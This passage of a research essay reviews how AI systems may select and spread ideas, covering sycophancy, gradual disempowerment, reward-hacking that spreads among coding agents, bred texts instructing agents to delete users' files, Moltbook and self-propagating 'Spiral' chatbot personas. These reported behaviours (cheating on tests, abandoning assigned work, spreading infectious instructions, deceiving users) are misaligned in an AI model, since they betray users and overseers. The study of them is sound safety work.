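This comes to 25% if the test has no relation to true value, 17% at a correlation of 0.5, and still 10% at 0.8.

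A standard result for such distributions is that, if scores and true values vary by the same amount, selection that raises the average score by 1 raises the expected true value by their correlation, ρ. Selecting on an imperfect test therefore does some good on average if the correlation is positive. But the simulation copies whole models, so a harmful belief can spread because it scores well itself or because the models that hold it score well for other reasons. Eventually every surviving model may descend from the same few ancestors and share the belief, a state biologists call fixation. Selection then can't remove the belief unless new variation appears.

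Something similar could happen in the market. If people choose an assistant because it writes the best code, they also get its advice about marriage, and that advice spreads even though they didn't choose the assistant for it.

In another version of the simulation, beliefs came from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on average, while neutral ones scored lower. Selection on the score therefore removes neutral beliefs without favoring benign beliefs over deceptive ones. For example, removing all the neutral beliefs from a set of 45 benign, 45 neutral and 10 deceptive ones would raise the deceptive share from 10% to 18%. In Eicher's runs, the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, and the final deceptive share was 32%. These figures overstate the increase, because the 32% also includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other clusters.

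Eicher then added mutation, which randomly replaced some of a model's beliefs in each generation. With strong selection, average scores rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not improve. Better tests reduced deceptive beliefs but also lowered models' scores, which would be commercially unwelcome. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. Only a combination of better tests, changing questions and mutation increased true value and reduced deceptive beliefs while keeping scores about the same.

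The simulation can't be used to estimate how common such beliefs are in real models, because Eicher chose the clusters and their scores. But real tests do miss important things. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two published tests of sycophancy ranked the same models in opposite orders. One mostly measured agreement with factual claims, while the other measured a broader kind of affirmation. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on the first and the least on the second, so a company that chose models by one test could easily make the other problem worse.

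### Is this natural selection or breeding?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection already acts on AI because models vary, new versions inherit traits from old ones, and the more successful ones get more use and have more descendants. He expects competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems and let them make more decisions. He also expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with few moral constraints, because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

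The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that the basic conditions for natural selection are present but reject the conclusion that AI will become selfish. They think selection produces selfishness when it is blind, whereas people control which AI models get copied, much as breeders choose which dogs reproduce and usually avoid those that bite (Boudry 2025, *The Selfish Machine*). Boudry also expects market competition to make AI safer if customers want safety, as it did for aviation. But both philosophers agree that AI systems could be dangerous if they escaped human control and reproduced by themselves.

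So far the evidence supports their view on selfishness. Nothing in the GPT-4o episode or "Moloch's Bargain" shows a model trying to protect itself or gain power, and flattery is very submissive behavior. OpenAI also acted like a breeder when it noticed an unwanted trait and withdrew the model within days.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that breeding makes AI safe for its users. OpenAI did not intend to breed a flatterer. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and a thumbs-up is easier to see than a lost friendship. Airlines became safer partly because everyone can see a crash, but someone who refuses to apologise to a friend on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was bad. Customers' wishes are also less clear than Boudry's argument requires. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned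 truthfulness more than any other value they wanted from AI, yet participants in their own study gave the most accurate assistant the lowest ratings.

Breeders may also have different interests from the people who live with the results. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry object that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or virality. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it isn't reassuring about values, because cigarettes spread widely while killing many smokers.

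Knowing whether selection is blind or deliberate is therefore little help in predicting whether the values it spreads are beneficial. The distinction matters more for what people can do about those values. When a company chooses which model to release or which message to publish, its customers can complain and a court can hold it responsible. If AI systems ever reproduced without anyone choosing, people would have no one to complain to or hold responsible.

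## Does AI remove the limits on how harmful a successful idea can be?

A tobacco company can lose many of its customers to cancer, but it can't lose all of them. Ideas have mostly faced a similar limit, because they needed living people to pass them on. Jan Kulveit, who helped introduce the idea of gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper, argues that AI is removing this limit. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that paper describes people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems outperform human experts in one field after another. Kulveit developed the cultural part in an essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, named after the belief behind the cattle-killing of 1856–57. His argument runs roughly as follows:

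1. Until recently, ideas spread only through people, so human memory, attention and survival determined which ideas could last.
2. An idea that destroyed its hosts also destroyed its own means of spreading, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be.
3. AI systems can now create ideas, select among them and pass them on, both to people and to one another.
4. If an idea spreads mainly among AI systems, its success no longer depends on what happens to the people it affects.
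5. Ideas can therefore be more harmful to people than before and still last.

Kulveit illustrates the old limit with cake recipes, which never run to millions of words or kill the cook. He compares the new situation, in which AI also transmits culture, to disease. The trade-off between virulence and transmission protects only the species that a pathogen depends on. Deer mice, for example, carry a hantavirus that barely affects them but kills more than a third of the people who develop its lung disease. Those deaths don't slow the virus, because it spreads among mice.

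Others had similar worries earlier. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that evolution, including the evolution of ideas, could produce ever more complex societies that contained nothing people value. In one of his scenarios, digital copies of human minds outsource their mental functions to specialised modules until nobody conscious is left. He wanted to weaken the assumption that past progress will continue, and wasn't predicting this outcome. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected AI that changes people's minds to progress slowly, defences to improve, and society's collective reasoning to suffer some damage, though not a massive amount.

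### Can an idea survive without human hosts?

A disease model with two kinds of host shows what the argument requires. Suppose each person who holds an idea passes it to *a* other people and *c* AI systems, and each AI system that carries it passes it to *b* people and *d* other AI systems. The number of hosts eventually grows in each round by a factor of

R = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

The idea spreads if R is above 1. For example, R is 1.4 if *a* is 0.5, *b* is 2, *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3. If the idea kills people before they can pass it on, *a* and *c* fall to zero, R falls to 0.3, the value of *d*, and the idea dies out. But if *d* were 1.2, meaning that each AI system passed the idea to 1.2 others, it would keep spreading among AI systems and killing people indefinitely.

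So the limit disappears only if AI systems can keep an idea going by themselves, with *d* above 1. Below that, AI can still weaken the limit. With *b* at 2 and *d* at 0.3, an idea could last even if its holders never convinced another person, as long as 36 in every 100 of them passed it to an AI system.

Kulveit's own example of an idea spreading through AI still depended partly on people. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. People wrote both the joke and the article, and if the glue had killed the journalist, the next articles would have warned readers not to eat it.

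Researchers also disagree about how independently AI makes culture. *Memetic Capture* calls AI the first technology that can take part in cultural evolution as an autonomous agent. Guilbeault and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Henry Farrell and others that compares large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which reorganise what people produce. AI can create new ideas. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing its most famous move at 1 in 10,000. But people studied that move and spread it, as they spread the glue recipe.

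AI systems also run on hardware that people maintain, so an idea that killed enough people would shut down its AI hosts too. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson says that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and agrees that this constraint will disappear once AI makes human labour obsolete. If so, the limit on how harmful a successful idea can be depends more on how much of the economy still needs people than on whether chatbots can talk to one another.

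### How strict was the old limit?

The Xhosa prophecy movement collapsed because its prophecies kept failing, while most of its believers were still alive. Kulveit says the belief died with the community it destroyed, but the Xhosa now number more than nine million, as a reader points out in the comments on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. AI need not remove the kind of limit that ended the movement, because people can still see what happens to those who adopt an idea and can drop it themselves when it disappoints them.

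"Memetic Capture" describes ideas' dependence on human hosts as a weak guardrail, which seems right. This dependence still allowed a lot of harm, as with kuru and the toxic immortality elixirs that people in China took for centuries. Books had also already allowed ideas to outlast everyone who believed them, although a book still needs a reader.

A third reader asks why the same argument doesn't apply to social media, where platforms spread ideas whether or not the believers are sane or powerful. Social media has done harm without threatening humanity's survival, so this reader expects AI to do similarly limited harm. They put the chance of harm that does threaten survival at about 10%, assuming people have advanced AI advisers that do what their users intend. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI may write most of whatever replaces today's mostly human-written posts.

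### Indifference and hostility

Harmful ideas won't necessarily do better if human welfare stops affecting which ideas spread. One critic of the essay observes that most ideas have never needed Xhosa hosts, yet world culture has not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Similarly, most animal viruses can't infect people at all. In terms of the Price equation, removing the old limit would take away one source of positive covariance between an idea's spread and its benefit, which might leave the covariance near zero.

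Indifference can still do great harm when people have something that others want. Most people who held ideas about empire lived in Britain, and the ideas spread there even though the Xhosa lost their land as a result. Kulveit doesn't assume hostility either. He thinks ideas are less likely to make people destroy themselves directly than to persuade them to pour resources into spreading those ideas through AI. Such an idea would spread further by using up people's resources, so selection could favour harm even if no human or machine intended it.

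Another objection is that the ideas that spread best among language models might exploit quirks of those models. Such ideas could be too strange to persuade people, and they needn't help AI gain power. This is possible, but language models learn from human writing and share many human content biases, so an idea they keep repeating may well appeal to people too. Nobody has measured how often that happens (*b* in the two-host model).

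### Can people refuse?

People also own property, vote and choose what to read. Davidson argues that even if AI produces most culture, people will decide what sells as long as they have most of the money. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status. Others would copy the people who prospered by choosing culture that helped them. An ideology that called for human extinction might no longer weaken the groups promoting it, but it would still have to attract people who don't want to die.

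Kulveit replies that economists usually take preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so money doesn't protect people from an idea that changes what they want to buy. He says anonymous political accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people running them. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. He also thinks an idea that made Musk much less effective, such as one that left him addicted to his phone, would not do well.

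Both have a point, but Davidson's argument is stronger for success than for wellbeing, because a value can make someone rich and admired while making them miserable. Bostrom had also given reasons to doubt that property would be enough. Others may steal it or get the law changed, and each person may rely on someone else to protect a shared value. Owners' preferences may also drift. If 1% of the people who still held a value lost it each year and nobody took it up again, half would have lost it after 69 years without losing any property.

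One of Davidson's readers makes a better case for optimism. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who criticised aristocrats, because hardly anyone who flattered them was as witty. AI could make wit easy to produce, so groups that paid for only 1% of AI content might still produce work nearly as engaging as the other 99%. The bell-curve arithmetic used earlier partly supports this. The best of 1,000 drafts would be about 3.2 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one, and the best of 100,000 would be about 4.4. The larger side has a real advantage, but producing a hundred times as many drafts makes its best one only a little more than one standard deviation more appealing.

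### What exactly would go wrong?

Critics of gradual disempowerment often complain that it is too abstract. When a reader of the Xhosa essay asked for concrete examples, Kulveit gave these:

- People come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources.
- People are persuaded to upload their minds to computers, with unclear results.
- People decide to "merge with AI" in a way that leaves them as puppets.
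- People plug themselves into machines that give them constant pleasure, and stop caring about the real world.
- A culture shaped by AI gradually restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm.
- Ideologies that claim to have solved morality ask people to sacrifice resources for fairly random purposes.

A reader in Belgium found this list useful because everything on it could happen while elections and property rights continued. If a robot tried to kill this reader or take their savings, the police would stop it, and a government that allowed such things would lose the next election. The scenarios on the list can happen only if people agree to them, unlike a violent takeover by AI, which is a more familiar danger.

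The same reader doubts that they amount to a special crisis, and imagines people who each own some stars. Amy leaves most of her wealth to a digital copy of herself, which keeps modifying itself until it wants things she would have rejected. Bob fills his planets with happy, ordinary people. Charles does the same, but rearranges his stars so that they support a hundred times as many people. If Amy's stars produce nothing of value, her mistake loses one unit of value compared with Bob, while Bob's lack of ambition loses 99 units compared with Charles. On this view, people misuse their resources to different degrees, and Amy's misuse isn't the most wasteful.

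That conclusion depends on adding up happy lives. If "beneficial" means what people endorse on reflection, Bob got the future he wanted and Amy did not. The example also treats their choices as independent. If an appealing idea led nearly everyone to choose as Amy did, few people would be left to show the others a better alternative.

### Would people notice in time?

"Memetic Capture" argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but might not notice cultural change that harms them, because culture also shapes what they want. Kulveit expects disempowerment to "probably feel fine", since people's culture will include reasons to see giving the future to AI as moral progress.

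Some evidence suggests that people can miss AI's influence on them. X users underestimated how far their feeds departed from their own values, and many people who used a biased writing assistant thought it was balanced. But the decline of the word "delve" suggests that people do sometimes notice. The claim is also hard to test if being content with one's values counts as a sign of having been captured. A fairer test would be to tell people how they came to hold a value and see whether they still want it.

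Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses the trend. People interpret what is happening to them, join movements, and resist when they feel pushed. They also act on what they expect, much as depositors who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Opposition to AI could therefore start well before the worst effects. But Jedlička thinks the social conflict could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

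Speed could make harmful ideas harder to resist. "Memetic Capture" warns that AI can generate and test ideas faster than societies can develop defences. If an idea starts with 1,000 holders and that number doubles every year, it reaches a billion people in about 20 years, so later adopters can see how earlier ones fared. If the number doubles every month, the idea reaches a billion people in about 20 months, before anyone could see a harm that takes two years to appear.

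AI can produce ideas much faster than people can adopt them. Models might go through thousands of versions of an idea overnight, but people still have to read the result, be persuaded and stay persuaded. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation had worn off within months. Fast generation is therefore more worrying for ideas that lead quickly to an irreversible decision, such as giving away one's property, than for ideas that require lasting belief.

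### Can groups still weed out bad habits?

Groups that adopt a harmful practice may fall behind groups that don't, even if individuals don't notice the problem. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* examines whether this competition still limits harm when AI makes people's work more alike. In its simulation, people learn a skill by copying the most skilled person they can find. A learner who copies someone with skill *z* gets a skill drawn from a lopsided bell curve that peaks at z − α, where α is the typical loss in copying, and has a spread of β, which measures how much learners vary.

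People can use AI as a complement, for advice while they do the work, or as a substitute that does most of it. Both uses reduce copying errors and variety, but substitution reduces them more. If all *N* people in a group use AI the same way, the group's average skill rises in each generation by about

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The table applies this to 1,000 people, using one set of values from the paper. It also gives the average learner's skill relative to the person they copied.

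| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner compared with person copied | Group's gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.80 | 0.475 | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 1.37 |

Individuals do best by letting AI do the work, but their group then improves only half as fast. A group improves through the few learners who surpass the person they copied, and heavy AI use makes such learners rarer.

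The simulated people also copied each other's way of using AI, favouring those with more skill. When populations started with 10% early adopters, the one that used AI as a substitute led at first, but the one that used it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations. When all three approaches competed in a single mixed population, substitution took over. Complementary use won only when people were divided into groups and mostly met members of their own. In one simulation, it was enough for 85% of encounters to be within the group, but across a broader set of 100 runs with other parameter values, the threshold was above 90%.

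The model shows only that group selection could work. The researchers deliberately chose parameter values for which complementary use could help groups in the long run, and they acknowledge that the underlying theory of skill lacks strong empirical support. They also left out the possibility that AI speeds up learning enough to make up for the lost variety.

The model is even less reassuring about values, because values seldom have a visible score like the skills in the model do. It also assumes that groups stay different if they seldom meet, but groups that never meet could still become alike by using the same few AI assistants. If every group held the same values, competition between groups could not favour better ones.

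### Was culture already drifting?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this safeguard was failing before AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that the world's cultures are less varied than they were centuries ago, face weaker selection, and change faster from within. He is concerned with norms and status markers, which friends and colleagues tend to share. Someone can try a new song or tool alone, but trying a new norm takes a whole community, so selecting good norms requires many different communities, some of which fail.

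Hanson thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that norms are therefore drifting away from what helps societies survive. He cites falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. He estimates that the world has a little more than half a century of progress left at previous rates. If he is right, Kulveit overstates how well the old limits were working, and AI would remove what little was left of them.

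AI systems with human-level minds might share the problem, because they would learn their norms from human culture. Hanson expects them to face much stronger selection, since people could copy them faster than the economy grows and the AIs' wages would fall to subsistence. Cultural variety could increase or decrease, because cheap communication would make their cultures more alike, but different groups might handle the transition to digital minds differently. He sees no reason for them to drift less than people do. He also worries that strict human control would stop them from forming their own cultures, and counts this as a drawback of AI safety efforts.

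But stronger selection among digital minds would not necessarily protect people, because it would remove ideas that harmed digital minds, much as selection among deer mice protects mice. It might not make digital minds' lives good either, since in one of Bostrom's scenarios constant drudgery outcompetes other ways of living. Hanson's proposal makes most sense if the aim is a civilisation that lasts, whoever belongs to it.

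### What evidence would help?

The most direct test would be to put ideas into a large population of AI agents, keep people out, and see which ideas persist. Researchers could then show the surviving ideas to people and measure how many adopt them and how those adopters fare. The results would support Kulveit's argument if harmful ideas lasted longer among agents than in similar groups of people and people readily adopted them, but would weaken it if the surviving ideas were mostly harmless or incomprehensible.

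Researchers could also check whether people still learn from one another's mistakes. If Davidson's reply is right, adoption should fall once an idea has visibly harmed its early adopters, even if AI keeps promoting it. If adoption kept rising anyway, wealth and free choice would look like much weaker protection against harmful ideas.

"Memetic Capture" proposes an index of human influence over a society's culture. It is a weighted average of four measures: how much of the widely consumed culture people create, how much of the selection they do, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how varied the culture of AI systems is. A fall in the index would support the claim that AI is replacing people as hosts and selectors, but it would not show whether the change was harmful, because the index could fall if people lost interest in one another or if AI wrote excellent textbooks.

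*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm by studying whether real conversations with chatbots lead people to misperceive reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. It counts deferring to a chatbot as disempowerment only if this leads to one of those outcomes. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If so, the earliest evidence may come from people who work closely with an assistant. It would be a bad sign if the people whose judgement had become most distorted were also the most successful and the most widely copied.

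## Have harmful patterns already spread through AI systems?

In experiments, AI systems have readily picked up bad behaviour from one another. Outside the laboratory, some people have spent months spreading texts that their chatbots wrote. But a pattern can appear in many places without spreading, since thousands of people may get the same odd answer because they use the same model. To show that a pattern spreads, researchers have to show that exposure to it makes a person or AI system more likely to adopt it. The best evidence of this concerns cheating by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.

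### Cheating among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

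When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others, which would exaggerate that gap, so Vaid also planted cheats in the file and changed one detail at a time.

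| Change | Share that cheated without it | Share that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the file (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the file (GPT-4.1) | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat in the file (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 17% | 58% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest teammate, cheat not labelled | 76% | 15% |
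| Two warnings from honest teammates, cheat not labelled | 76% | 3% |

Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned. Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

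Agents that see an accepted cheat learn how to cheat and that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. Just telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 44% to cheat, compared with 6% of agents that weren't told. When Vaid removed the labels from the file but left the cheat in, 74 of 84 agents still copied it.

Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results don't hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

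Vaid also tested whether agents went on cheating on a new problem with an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted did so, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So the trick spread easily, but any general willingness to cheat mostly ended with the conversation.

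In larger networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

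The planted agent can't have caused all of this. Only its six neighbours (about 3% of the agents free to choose) could have seen its code by the time 11% were cheating. Most of the early cheaters must therefore have worked out the trick some other way. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. In networks that worked on a different problem, all 3,055 submissions were honest.

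The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside this study, in which agents found ways to cheat posted on a shared message board. It adds that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for them.

### Breeding ideas for agents

Cheating helped Vaid's agents pass a test. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would also spread ideas unrelated to their tasks, such as a love of whales or the belief that AI should dominate people. They had a language model write texts promoting each idea, measured how well the texts spread among agents, and had the model rewrite them over several generations, favouring those that spread best.

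Some ideas spread well in teams of six agents that were supposed to be writing software. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents dropped their assigned work and began planning software to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas generally spread less well. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents.

In another test, agents formed chains in which each agent met one new agent, then lost its memory of the conversation and kept only its files. Ideas often changed along the way. A text about American dominance turned into a remark that the agents depended on the Linux operating system. The new version spread just as well but no longer promoted America. The texts that survived best included instructions to copy them word for word.

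Papadopoulos and colleagues also bred texts that told agents to carry out an action, such as deleting a user's files. When an agent stored one of these texts in the file it read on waking, the text infected the next agent 55% of the time, so it would keep spreading if each such agent met at least two others. When an agent stored the text elsewhere, the rate was 17%.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas almost completely protected agents, even when the researchers tried to breed texts that would overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Agents with work to do were also less likely to spread these texts, mostly because the work distracted them.

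### A social network for AI agents

The researchers' method failed to produce a text that spread well in a simulated social network. They also examined a real one, Moltbook, and found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence of great success.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and quickly became famous. Its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, starting a religion about crustaceans and writing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined whether people were prompting this behavior. The agents' software activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15% posted regularly and 55% irregularly. None of six viral themes clearly started with an agent acting by itself. Four appeared to involve people, one followed the site's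 own suggestions, and one was unclear.

Timing is only an indirect clue, and irregular posters were no more likely than others to write promotional posts. Still, Li found other reasons to doubt that the agents had developed a culture of their own. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and four accounts wrote nearly a third of all comments. According to an earlier analysis that Li cites, about a third of messages duplicated viral templates, and a few people with scripts can produce that much repetition.

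Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give more reason to think the agents influenced one another. In *MoltNet*, they followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and moved towards the norms of their communities. It is less clear whether any of this was harmful. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study that classified 27% of posts as harmful, but that figure doesn't show that agents learned to write such posts from one another.

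### Spiral personas

The best-known case involving people is much less well measured. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described a recurring kind of chatbot character. These "Spiral personas" claimed to be conscious and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and AI unity. They also encouraged users to help other people evoke similar characters.

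Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the following months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. In a typical case, a persona "awakened" in someone's ChatGPT conversations in April. In May the user introduced it on Reddit, often as half of a "dyad", with a long manifesto the persona had written. By June the pair had a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights, or a collection of short texts called "seeds", meant to evoke such personas in other people's chats. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked. By July the AI was writing nearly all the user's posts. Interest declined in August.

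Nearly all the cases seemed to start with GPT-4o, although users often moved their personas to other models later. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March started the rise in cases, and thinks a memory feature added on 10 April may also have contributed. The sycophantic update in late April came too late to have started it.

The link to GPT-4o is plausible but weaker than it looks. Lopez cites an estimate that GPT-4o answered 65% of ChatGPT queries at the time, so most cases would probably have involved it even if it was no more prone to these personas than other models. The sudden rise is also inconclusive, because it could have come from a changed model giving many people the same kind of character at once or from users spreading seeds to one another.

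Lopez's report has no count of cases, so nobody can tell whether there were hundreds or hundreds of thousands. It also has no comparison group. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but didn't check how common these are among other ChatGPT users on Reddit. Lopez also found people through their public posts, so these personas would seem good at getting people to post even if most users never mentioned theirs to anyone.

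The report doesn't measure harm either. Lopez thinks most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but says that psychosis was the exception and that some cases were benign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who showed a chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the user that discovering something secret had put them in danger. Such cases show that the harm is real, but not how often it happens.

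### Were the users victims?

One reader of Lopez's post argued that the users were willing participants. If they believed that their chatbots were conscious and in trouble, posting manifestos for them was misguided altruism, and many people with that belief would do the same. The reader compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians believe it.

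Lopez replied that the users' consent doesn't make the personas any less parasitic, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling. Lopez agreed that users often acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought the personas had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. Other readers suspected that those users already thought of themselves as unrecognised geniuses.

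People can consent to things that harm them, as smokers do. But users' reasons still matter for predicting what spreads. If people pass on these texts because they think the personas are conscious, a good argument against this should slow the spread. If they just enjoy the company of others with the same hobby, the argument might make little difference. Lopez's evidence comes mostly from what the personas wrote, so it can't show which reason was more common.

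### What the parasite analogy predicts

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) takes the analogy further by arguing that what reproduces is the pattern of information that can pass between people and models. It treats the persona as a symptom of this pattern, so a persona could be sincerely kind while the pattern spreads in a way that harms people.

The post also predicts that different routes of spread will favour different levels of harm, because they demand different things from people.

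| Route | What the pattern needs from a person | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with a persona | To keep coming back | Low |
| Public posting | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Training data for future models | To upload a text once | Potentially very high |
| One AI system to another | Nothing | Unclear, since harming people no longer slows the spread |

For example, a persona that leads its user to post ten times a day for three weeks, until the user burns out, produces 210 posts. A persona that leads its user to post once a week would take about four years to match that. But this is a reason to expect harmful personas only if the personas that lead to intense posting also tend to be harmful, which nobody has shown.

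The post predicted that distinct strains of the personas would appear within about a year, each suited to its own route or audience. Finding that the personas still looked much the same in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. The post also predicted that their behaviour, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, would outlast their imagery.

No systematic survey seems to have tested these predictions. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) still describes the spiral as the central image in communities interested in AI sentience, which counts slightly against the prediction about imagery. But it relies on Lopez's 2025 report for this, so it may be out of date. The prediction about strains is also hard to refute because, according to the post, they would take longer to appear if few people were involved.

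### After GPT-4o

The retirement of GPT-4o could have been a useful test. If the personas had come to spread by themselves, they should have survived in other models, but if they depended on GPT-4o's tendencies, they should have faded.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after many complained. Lopez saw the personas decline that month, but new cases kept appearing. OpenAI (2026) said some users had needed more time to move their work to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's style. It removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

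Even then, developers could still use GPT-4o. Some ChatGPT users were making their own replacements, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). Developers will lose access too on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Nobody appears to have counted Spiral personas before and after any of these dates.

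The campaign to save GPT-4o is better documented. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures in October 2026. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in February. The campaigners' demands have shrunk from restoring the model to publishing it, and then to at least not deleting it.

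Lopez suggests that GPT-4o inspired the first campaign, and worries that future models will learn that this tactic works. But people also campaign to save cancelled television shows, so a campaign can start without any prompting from the thing being saved. QbitAI describes a study of nearly 1,500 posts, which found that some campaigners relied on GPT-4o for work while others valued it as a companion. The campaign shows that people became attached to a model, but it isn't good evidence that a self-spreading pattern led them to campaign.

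### Sydney and the pizza glue

Patterns can also reach new models through the text that developers train them on. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional character called Sydney. Microsoft soon changed the chatbot, but journalists and users had already published many of Sydney's conversations. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models write 4,536 fables. For some of these, they told the model only that it was Sydney. They report that newer models can imitate the character, and give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated phrases much as Sydney had. One example is weak evidence, since models often write like that anyway. Even if the models did imitate Sydney, they did so because the researchers asked them to.

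The glue-on-pizza advice described earlier came back through news coverage, and an invented eye disease spread in a similar way. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* reports that academics made up the disease in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and that language models later told people asking for medical information that it was real. A couple of documents that a model could find or learn from were enough to spread the false claim, even without it being popular.

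### Selection or repetition?

In the Sydney, glue and eye disease cases, models repeated something they had read, and nobody has shown that it outcompeted an alternative.

Spiral personas are harder to classify. Some users were upset to find that other people had the same "insights", and thought someone had stolen them. Lopez takes this as a sign that the themes often arose independently, which is a reason to doubt that they spread from person to person. Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some support for this, because similar themes were common both in the texts they bred and in unselected texts. Themes of consciousness and persistence, for instance, appeared in 99% of the selected texts and 96% of the unselected ones. Language models seem to associate such themes with spreading ideas. Removing the themes usually made harmful texts spread less well, so selection could still favour the themes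 a little.

The seeds are the most likely place to find selection among Spiral personas, because users tested them and passed them on. Showing selection would require collecting many seeds, recording how often people reused each one, and checking whether the popular ones had something in common.

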